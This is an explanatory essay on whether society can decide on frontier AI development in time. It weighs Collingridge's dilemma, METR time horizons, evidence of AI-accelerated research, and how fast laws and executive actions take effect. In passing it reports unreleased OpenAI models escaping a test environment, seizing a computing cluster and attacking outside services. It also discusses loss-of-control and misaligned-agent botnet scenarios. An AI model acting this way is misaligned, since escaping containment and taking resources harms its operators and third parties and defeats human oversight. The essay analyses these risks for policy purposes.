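# Can a society decide whether to continue frontier AI development before the decision is out of its hands?

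## What is being decided, and what it means to decide too late

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train them, and each keeps training stronger ones. Since 2023, researchers, employees of these companies and politicians have argued about whether this should continue, slow down or stop. Their debate can affect the outcome only while someone is still able to choose. Public decisions take time, and the models improve in the meantime, so a society could reach a considered view after it has lost the means to act on it.

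### How a model becomes stronger

A model of this kind is a neural network, a large set of simple processing units arranged in layers and joined by connections of varying numerical strength, called weights. Training makes a new or stronger model. An algorithm feeds examples through the network and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. Inference is the running of an existing model for its users. Both use compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The statistician William Fithian told Nautilus in November 2026 that OpenAI probably needed four to six months and more than 100,000 chips to train its model GPT-6 Astra.

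Developers can make an AI system more capable by using more compute and data in its initial training, by refining it after that training (post-training), or by letting it use more compute to work through intermediate steps before it answers. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from the last two. AI systems also do a growing share of the research and engineering behind the next AI systems, a practice known as automated AI research. A rule that limited only the size of training runs would therefore miss part of the growth in capability.

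Rodriguez (2026), in an explainer for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that companies could stop building stronger models tomorrow and people could keep using existing ones, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, exactly as they do today.

### Why development continues when nobody decides

According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AI is developing and spreading in the United States and much of the world under very few rules made for it. Most risk management is voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to require parts of it by law.

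A company can choose to hold back, as OpenAI did in 2026 when it paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that Astra was extremely good at hacking. Rodriguez treats this as the exception. A company that waits loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals, so none wants to go first, even if all would prefer a slower pace. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allows the company to relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. Nautilus reported that, as of November 2026, the governments of the United States and China had both refused to slow AI through regulation.

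If a society doesn't decide, AI development therefore continues. A parliament that spends a year on hearings allows another year of development, whether or not any of its members would have voted for it. According to Rodriguez, two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, but their opinion has no effect on a training run until someone turns it into a rule that companies obey.

### From the 2023 letter to the 2026 letter

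The present dispute took shape with the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter published on 22 March by a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It said the pause should be "public and verifiable" and include all key actors, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. During the pause, developers and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. The letter also objected on principle to leaving such choices to "unelected tech leaders". It gathered more than 31,000 signatures, but the laboratories continued training.

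Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who shared the fear. When a group of them debated the idea later in 2023, the organisers could find nobody to defend a simple six-month pause, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*. Most participants expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway. Chips would keep improving during the pause, so developers would make one large jump at the end instead of several small ones, an effect known as compute overhang. The most careful companies would also be the most likely to comply, while their rivals caught up. The one real benefit would be more time for research on controlling AI systems and for social and political preparation.

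In the second letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing down, but did not ask for a halt. Their reason was that at present "the world lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress".

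The 2023 signatories had assumed that laboratories could choose to stop, or that governments could make them. The employees, three years later and with a closer view, doubted that any means of stopping existed. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, examined the reasoning in the employees' letter and found empirical evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research. It found much less evidence on how far automation would speed up capabilities or how dangerous that would be, but still judged some preparation worthwhile. By September several chief executives, including Amodei, were calling for a slower pace, and President Trump had rejected the idea.

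### Four possible decisions

A society has at least four decisions open to it, though people on all sides speak of "slowing down AI" as if it were one policy.

A society can choose to continue, letting companies train stronger models as fast as money and chips allow. There are serious reasons to do so, usually faster growth and new medicines. In NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), smaller developers also argue that a freeze would lock in whoever leads when it starts, and opponents of an American slowdown expect Chinese firms to overtake American ones. A government that weighed these reasons and chose to continue would have made a decision. If development continues by default, companies train the same models, but nobody has to give reasons or say what evidence would change their mind.

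A society can pace frontier AI development, which means slowing the growth of capabilities without halting it, "so that risk prevention has time to keep up", in Amodei's words (quoted in Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*). The Institute for Progress considers the term vague and proposes a conditional version, in which regulators would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Companies that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move compute and staff to safety research or to spreading the use of existing models. Progress might still be much faster than it is today, so agreeing to "pace" development does not by itself commit anyone to much.

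A society can pause the development of models stronger than today's. The 2023 letter asked for six months. In October 2026, Fithian, the philosopher Wesley Holliday and more than twenty colleagues proposed about ten years, with factories switching to chips that can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. On a conference panel that November, the safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause, and the entrepreneur Max Hodak answered that a training ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin, 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). Fithian responds to this kind of worry by arguing that a training run on the scale of Astra's is very hard to hide. That seems right for the first years of a pause. But if researchers keep finding ways to train strong models with less compute, inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller runs, and Hodak's objection would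 grow stronger the longer the pause lasted.

Finally, a society can prohibit development. A 2025 statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human ability, until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. The burden of proof would fall on the ban's opponents, whereas a pause with an end date lapses unless someone renews it.

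### Collingridge's dilemma

The worry about deciding too late is older than AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave it its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, he argued, people can still control it but do not know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Legal scholars use a related term, the "pacing problem", for the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. The term does not refer to pacing as a policy.

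Collingridge defined the control cost of a decision as the cost of applying a remedy if the decision proves mistaken, and he advised societies to prefer options with a low control cost. He listed several causes of high control cost. A technology becomes entrenched as other activities adapt to it. Competition between firms or states narrows the options until everyone is perfecting the same one. Experts with a stake in the technology resist criticism. Scale raises the control cost further, and he measured it by lead time, unit size, capital intensity and dependence on specialised infrastructure, with nuclear power among his cases.

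Frontier AI, including its data centres, fits this description closely, on the knowledge side too. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early risk entrenching ineffective measures, and those who wait for conclusive data leave society exposed.

But the dilemma does not always hold. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, restates it as a tension between knowledge of a risk and the capacity to control it, and describes cases in which one made up for a lack of the other. Nuclear power and aviation had poorly understood failure modes but few facilities, competent operators and broad agreement on strict control. In the early 1970s, biologists worried about the first recombinant DNA experiments and accepted a moratorium while experts assessed the danger. Regulators took the more common course with cars, letting millions of polluting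 vehicles onto the roads and cleaning them up afterwards. On this account, regulating late works as long as the harm involves no sudden collapse and nothing irreversible.

Frontier training shares some of the favourable features. It happens in few places and depends on chips from an unusually concentrated supply chain. Part of the investment is also recoverable, since a data centre that stops training can serve users. But the DNA researchers were a small community that depended heavily on public funding, while frontier developers are private companies competing for markets. The same article lists artificial intelligence among the weakly defined technologies, for which a rule easily covers too much or too little.

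Two further differences from Collingridge's account could make early control easier and late control harder. He expected ignorance at the early stage, but here the developers' own staff have described the danger in advance. Their warning is contested and partly speculative, but it is more than he thought a society would have. At the late stage, he expected control to be expensive. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) raises the worse possibility that when a technology spreads fast and its effects cascade, a late intervention may no longer work, however well informed it is and however much is spent. If AI systems also speed up AI research, the late stage could arrive sooner than experience with earlier technologies would suggest.

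### The test: decision time against the decision window

Collingridge's dilemma doesn't specify any lengths of time, but applying it to frontier AI requires two. Decision time, D, is the time from the first usable evidence to a rule that is in force and obeyed. The decision window, W, is the time from that same evidence to the point when a decision to stop or slow down could no longer be carried out. A society can decide in time only if D < W.

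Decision time has four parts:

D = detecting + deliberating + enacting + enforcing

Detecting means turning a first sign into a finding that officials accept. Deliberating is the argument over what to do about it. Enacting gives the decision legal force, and enforcing lasts until companies comply. Enforcing a pause could mean registering chips and checking what they compute. The stages can overlap, so the sum of their durations is an upper bound on the total time. It is still important to keep them separate because one can fail without the others. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) similarly distinguishes failures of detection from failures of action.

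Suppose, using invented figures, that detecting takes five months, deliberating twelve, enacting six and enforcing seven. D is then 30 months, and a window of 36 is enough. If faster progress cuts the window to 18 months, the society fails the test even though its institutions are no slower. If the legislature had settled in advance which findings would trigger which responses, deliberating and enacting might take only two months together. D would then fall to 14 months, and the society would pass again. The July 2026 letter can be read as a request to build such machinery before anyone has agreed to use it. Earlier evidence also helps, because the process then starts with more of the window left.

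A society that passes the test may still choose badly, or choose to continue development. If it fails, development continues whatever the public wants. Neither D nor W is known exactly, so the realistic question is how likely D is to be smaller than W.

### Three ways the window can close

Loss of control would take the decision out of society's hands most completely. Bengio and colleagues define it as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Even if a law then banned further development, people could no longer carry it out. In February 2026, using evidence from before December 2025, they judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this. According to the Institute for Progress, in July 2026 unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside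 services. The episode falls well short of the definition, because OpenAI afterwards paused and released models by its own choice. But it makes the February judgement a weak basis for confidence about later systems.

A country or company can no longer halt frontier AI development on its own once a rival has caught up. If a government forbids training on its own territory, the frontier may move elsewhere. How soon that happens depends on the catch-up time, which is how long a rival needs to reach the leader's level if the leader stops. David Bellamy of the Institute of Foundation Models, which is backed by the United Arab Emirates, told NPR that the institute's model was about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Automated AI research could shorten the catch-up time. Rodriguez argues that a company that pauses for a month today falls about a month behind, but that a rival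 whose AI did all of its research might gain several months' worth of progress in that time. An agreement between the rivals could still work after it was too late for any of them to act alone.

Collingridge himself described how a society can lose the decision through dependence, once a technology has become "part of the whole economics and social fabric" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism*, 2018). At least 700 million people a week were using leading AI systems by early 2026, and developers had announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. A halt to stronger models would leave existing ones running, so this use does not by itself rule out a halt. The obstacle is reliance on the next model, whether by investors who have paid for it in advance or by defenders of computer networks who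 need it to keep up with attackers. Dependence does not end the choice on any particular date. Stopping stays physically possible throughout, but each year fewer governments would be willing to accept the losses.

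## How much time capability growth leaves

The time left to decide has to be estimated, because it ends with an event that has not happened yet. The estimate depends on how fast AI systems are improving, how much AI itself adds to that speed, and how capable a system would have to become before a halt would fail. Researchers have measured the rate of improvement fairly well, but their measurements of AI's contribution are disputed. They have only forecasts to go on for the point at which a halt would fail, and most of those forecasts don't address that point directly.

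### The length of task a model can complete

The most widely quoted measure of improvement is the time horizon. METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests frontier models, proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The model is usually several times faster than the expert.

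METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then attempts each task six times, with tools for running code. METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results, which in simplified form is

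p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and k describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is always shorter.

OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about an hour and 50 minutes in 2025, and GPT-5, released that August, about two hours and 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours at the end of the year, and Claude Opus 4.6 about twelve in February 2026. The newest value is from METR's update of 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

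METR has published several doubling times for this series. They differ partly because growth has been faster since 2024, so each estimate depends on when the measurement starts. The last column below uses each doubling time to project growth from a working week (40 hours) to a working year (2,000 hours), which takes about 5.6 doublings.

| Doubling time | Basis | Growth per year | From a week to a year of work |
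|---|---|---|---|
| About 7 months | Models since 2019, estimated in 2025 | 3 times | 40 months |
| About 4 months | Chart before the November 2026 update | 8 times | 23 months |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | 10 times | 20 months |
| 89 days | Models since 2024, estimated in January 2026 | 17 times | 16 to 17 months |

The 89-day figure comes from a re-estimate in which METR (2026) ran 14 models on a larger set of tasks. In March METR corrected a statistical error that had affected its measurements, so 89 days is probably too short.

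The recent values are also much less certain than the early ones. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the set contained few very long tasks, and that METR had often guessed how long those took humans instead of measuring it. When a model solves nearly every task, its limit is hard to estimate. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra had expected the leading horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. The November figure is well above that, though METR obtained it with a different set of tasks.

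Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks for that update, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The new tasks ease the shortage of hard problems, but a forty-hour horizon still isn't equivalent to an employee's week of work. The human testers know little about a project when they start, so a task that takes them a week might take an experienced insider far less time. Most of the tasks also have answers that a program can check, and the models did much worse on work that needs judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful.

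### A steadier index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many standard tests into one score. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The order varies by subject, with Fable 5.1 ahead of Astra on software engineering.

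The leading ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI, using its own version of the index, finds a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Although the rise is fairly linear, it reflects much the same growth as METR's exponential curve. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the horizon would double every 4.3 months at 14 points a year.

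The index is more useful for showing whether progress has sped up recently. The Institute for Progress notes that, as of August 2026, Epoch AI's testing showed no recent speed-up. In a separate analysis of a longer period, Epoch found acceleration on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on a fourth, which tests models without external tools. Companies can train models intensively on problems whose answers a computer can check, and Epoch warns that other abilities may not have sped up in the same way.

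### When AI speeds up AI research

All these trends could speed up if AI does more of the research behind the next models. Researchers think of a change, write code to test it, run the experiment and decide what to try next. If a model does part of this work faster than people do, the next model arrives sooner and can take over more of it. Forecasters usually distinguish software engineering, where models are already strong, from "research taste", the ability to choose which experiments are worth running.

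AI progress will accelerate if each improvement speeds up research by more than the remaining problems get harder. As an invented example, suppose the first improvement takes six months and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before. Any number of improvements would then fit into 6 / (1 − 0.8) = 30 months, though a shortage of chips, experiments or data would eventually break the pattern. If every improvement took six months, only five would fit into the same period. The two cases would be hard to tell apart in the first year, when a society would benefit most from knowing which one it faced.

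A large gain for individual researchers can mean only a modest one for their company. If AI makes half of the work go twelve times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged, the whole job goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

Anthropic has published several measures of the effect. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although Anthropic says lines of code almost certainly overstate the productivity gain. In September the company said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February, where "led" means that Claude did the work under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

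OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports how often the company's agents, models that work through a task with tools, finish real research tasks on their own. From March to October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. OpenAI's researchers said the main ideas behind Astra came mostly from people. The company warns that staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved, which could have raised or lowered the success rate.

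### Has progress at Anthropic doubled?

The strongest evidence of an acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data, including unreleased models' scores, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), progress was 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

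METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. It saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but said its view on this had changed several times during the work.

Outsiders cannot check most of this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), company co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details would help other developers go faster. He may well be right, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement about the quantity that matters most for how long society has to decide.

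Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate from public evidence ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. METR acknowledged that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a single jump at Claude Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as steep as before, also matches the data well. Employees gave higher estimates in informal polls, saying the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but METR treated these answers as very weak evidence.

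Anthropic's earlier statements were more cautious. Its public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two times and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the safety document released with the model in September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of speed that it could attribute to AI. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR's later figure is higher partly because it includes newer, unreleased models. The difference between 1.5 and 2 matters for policy because Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D"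 section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold.

A doubling also falls short of a self-sustaining process. METR's interviewees said that AI mostly assists human researchers and contributes little on its own so far. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops were not yet self-sustaining. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. If spending does account for much of the speed, progress will slow when spending slows. This analysis is compatible with METR's finding, which ruled out only training compute as the explanation.

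### Benchmarks against real research work

Naam mainly objects that METR's chart measures the wrong thing. He calculates that on real work inside the companies, agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Time horizons extrapolated from the ECI are 33 times as long as his figure for OpenAI. He says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than forecast.

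How much this lengthens the window depends on the success rate one chooses. Fitting a curve like METR's to the two success rates that OpenAI published for each month, with the middle of each range as the task length, gives an 80% horizon that rises only from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October, which supports Naam. But the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling every five months, which is close to METR's trend. The calculation is rough because each curve is based on only two points, and the 80% values lie well outside the range that OpenAI measured.

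On these figures, agents are getting better at long tasks much faster than they are becoming dependable at short ones. Dependability matters a great deal for replacing a researcher but less for speeding up research, since a researcher who runs several agents at once can discard the failures if checking their output takes little effort. Naam is probably right that the headline horizon exaggerates what models do at work. But at 50% reliability, two hours is only about four doublings short of a forty-hour week, so his correction might add one and a half to two years to an estimate based on METR's chart. It would add far more if progress on real tasks stalled.

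### What the forecasts are forecasts of

The Institute for Progress cites statements by the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that put full automation of research at 2028, and a simple METR model in which AI can do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others were more tentative in a September 2026 paper. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, they wrote that some extrapolations pointed to AI automating research projects of several months by mid-2028, which would still leave people to decide which projects to start.

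*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts 1.5 years between AI that fully automates coding and AI that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The figure assumes development at full speed, and the group offers it "for the sake of example" and describes itself as highly uncertain. Without a date for the full automation of coding, the figure can't show how long society has to decide. A later section uses it to work out how much extra time could improve safety.

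METR's assessment of Anthropic moved some forecasters sharply. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, director of the AI Futures Project, expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027. Cotra says that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, which describes an extrapolation and is weaker than a prediction. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, sees a reasonable chance that within six months an AI disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. The magazine adds that most people who fear such outcomes think they are more likely to be a few years away. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz, who is also alarmed, puts the chance of AI fully automating AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

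Other statements come closer to estimating how much time is left. Common Dreams reports that Hinton said Congress has "maybe a year" left to act before it is too late. His deadline is for legislation, and it rests more on his judgement than on a published calculation. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence is arriving and that how humanity acts over the next year "will have great consequence", but he named no date after which action would fail. Fithian objected that Wang did not say Meta would slow down or ask the government to intervene. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That is a timeline for serious damage, and a society might still be able to halt development afterwards, perhaps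 with more political support than before.

The slowest of the prominent estimates comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with a proven record of accurate predictions) expected it in 2047. Both dates assume that it arrives before 2100. The survey's demanding definition requires the AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute ran the survey in April and May 2026, before the July attack by OpenAI's agents and before METR's work at Anthropic.

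### When strong AI arrives and when the window closes

The decision window could be short even if the 2050 median is accurate. To escape control, an AI system would need to be very good at hacking, copying itself and avoiding detection, but it would not need to outperform nearly every lawyer and accountant. Once a rival catches up, a country could lose its ability to halt frontier development alone, even if both countries' systems are still far from superintelligence. Dependence on AI could make a halt politically impossible even without further progress.

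The time to decide could also extend past the arrival of strong AI. If the first systems that outperform top experts run in a few data centres and remain under their owners' control, a government could still order the owners to stop. How long that remained possible would depend on how secure the systems were, how many copies existed and whether anyone had published or stolen the weights.

The length of the window depends heavily on which closing point is chosen. Suppose AI fully automates software engineering at the end of 2027 and an 18-month takeoff follows. Counted from December 2026, the window is about 12 months if it closes when the takeoff starts and about 30 if it closes when the takeoff ends. If automation comes two years later, the range is 36 to 54 months. These dates are assumptions, but 2027 is close to what the most worried forecasters expect, and 2029 allows for most of Naam's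 correction. They suggest planning for a window of roughly one to four and a half years, with a substantial chance that it is longer. The lower end depends on AI-driven acceleration continuing, which is the least certain part of the evidence.

The median estimate of the window is a poor guide to whether a society can decide in time. Suppose the median is 48 months, but there is a 30% chance that the window is under 18. A society that needs 30 months to decide would have at least a 30% chance of deciding too late, even though the median window is a year and a half longer than it needs.

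## How long public decisions take, and who would make them

A society that plans for a window of one to four and a half years needs institutions that can act within it. Several legislatures have now passed laws on frontier AI, and the time each took can be compared with that window. Most of these laws require companies to publish their safety procedures and report incidents, and none stops development. A halt would burden developers far more, so it would probably take longer to pass.

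### From proposal to enforcement

The table shows the time from a formal proposal to the day the rule binds companies. Deciding through legislation takes longer than this, because people must first detect a danger and persuade someone to write a bill.

| Measure | Proposed | Adopted | Binding | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | 2024 | August 2026 (enforcement) | 64 months |
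| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | 2024 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 80 and 88 months |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
| Illinois SB 315 | 2025 at the earliest | Passed early 2026 | – | Under 18 months to passage |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| FRONTIER Act (US Congress) | June 2026 | Not adopted by December 2026 | – | – |
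| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US Congress) | September 2026 | Not adopted by December 2026 | – | – |
| Executive Order 14409 | May 2026 (draft) | 2 June 2026 | Voluntary for companies | Weeks |
| Commerce Department letter to Anthropic | – | 12 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | Hours |

The 64-month figure makes EU lawmakers look a little slower than they were. The April 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers added them only after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Counted from that release, enforcement took about 44 months, which is still in the upper part of the window. Even a date written into law can move. In 2026 the EU postponed duties it had already enacted for high-risk uses such as hiring and medical devices.

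American states have been quicker. California's SB 53 took a year, but it followed a broader bill, SB 1047, which a senator introduced in February 2024 and the governor vetoed that September. Counting from SB 1047's introduction, California took 23 months, about as long as New York.

Congress has passed nothing comparable. In September 2026, three senators were promoting AI bills, but none could say when a vote might come (Stanciuc, 2026, *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*). Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, explained, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

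### What made the fast acts fast

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone.

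The department used an "is informed" letter, an export control tool that immediately imposes a licence requirement on a single company, so it did not have to draft a general rule or invite public comment. Anthropic controlled the servers the models ran on, so inspectors did not have to search for copies, and the company complied without waiting for a court ruling.

The executive order was slower but still took only a few months, because it needed only the president's consent. Anthropic announced in April that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking, and by May the White House had a draft order that would let the government test new models for 90 days before release. President Trump could also stop the order alone, and CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* reports that he withdrew it hours before the planned signing because he "didn't like certain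 aspects of it". He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as directing agencies to protect federal systems and work with companies on AI security. Officials finished the accompanying framework for frontier models in early August. The framework was voluntary, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) notes that it was still unpublished in mid-October.

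The government has also delayed a model's broad release without formal action. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared a broad launch by 8 July. These dates come from *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

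Legislatures can be fast too. The Patriot Act became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the 2008 bank rescue became law two weeks after the Treasury proposed it. Congress took about eight months after Enron's bankruptcy to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on company accounts, and 22 months after the collapse of Lehman Brothers to pass the Dodd-Frank Act on finance. The two quickest laws mostly gave money or powers to existing agencies, while the two slower ones set new rules for an industry and left regulators to work out many of the details.

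A short statute ordering an existing agency to stop a few named companies would look more like the first pair. But all four laws followed a disaster that everyone could see. If Congress needs one before it acts on AI, that disaster might be the one a pause was meant to prevent.

### What grows while a legislature deliberates

If a quantity doubles every d months, then over a process of T months it grows by a factor of

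G = 2^(T/d)

The table applies this to three of METR's doubling times for the time horizon. The last column starts from 40 hours, roughly the level of late 2026.

| Doubling time | Growth in 24 months | 40 hours becomes, after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 11-fold | About 11 working weeks |
| 4 months | 64-fold | About 15 months of work |
| 89 days | About 300-fold | About 6 years of work |

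A law written around the models that existed at its first hearing could take effect when models are very different. Speeding up the process helps a lot, because halving the time it takes reduces the growth factor over that time to its square root. With a four-month doubling time, growth is 64-fold if a legislature takes two years but 8-fold if it takes one.

A 300-fold increase in time horizon over two years means that models can do longer tasks, not that they become 300 times as dangerous. Nobody has established how danger rises with task length. The size of the increase also depends on the measure. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same two years would add only about 28 points to a leading score of 166. All of these projections assume that the trend continues.

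A legislature can move more slowly than AI advances, as long as it finishes before the decision is out of its hands. It can also write a law that goes out of date slowly, for example by letting an agency revise the capability thresholds as models change.

### Amodei's case against slow institutions

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argues that political institutions move too slowly to keep up with AI. In four years, he writes, AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If the trend continues for another year or two, he expects what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data centre". Congress can take several years to act, so it could start when AI looks like a toy and finish when such systems already exist. He thought the measures governments were then considering were at least a year behind.

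Until then, he had argued for lighter regulation. He says the dangers were still unclear in 2023 and 2024, and detailed laws would probably have imposed pointless duties while missing the real risks. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy, where requirements that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of the compliance effort. Laws are much harder to rewrite than company policies, so Anthropic supported transparency laws, which would produce the evidence needed to target later laws better.

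By June 2026 he thought the evidence had arrived. He proposed a system like the one for aircraft, in which independent experts would test models above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

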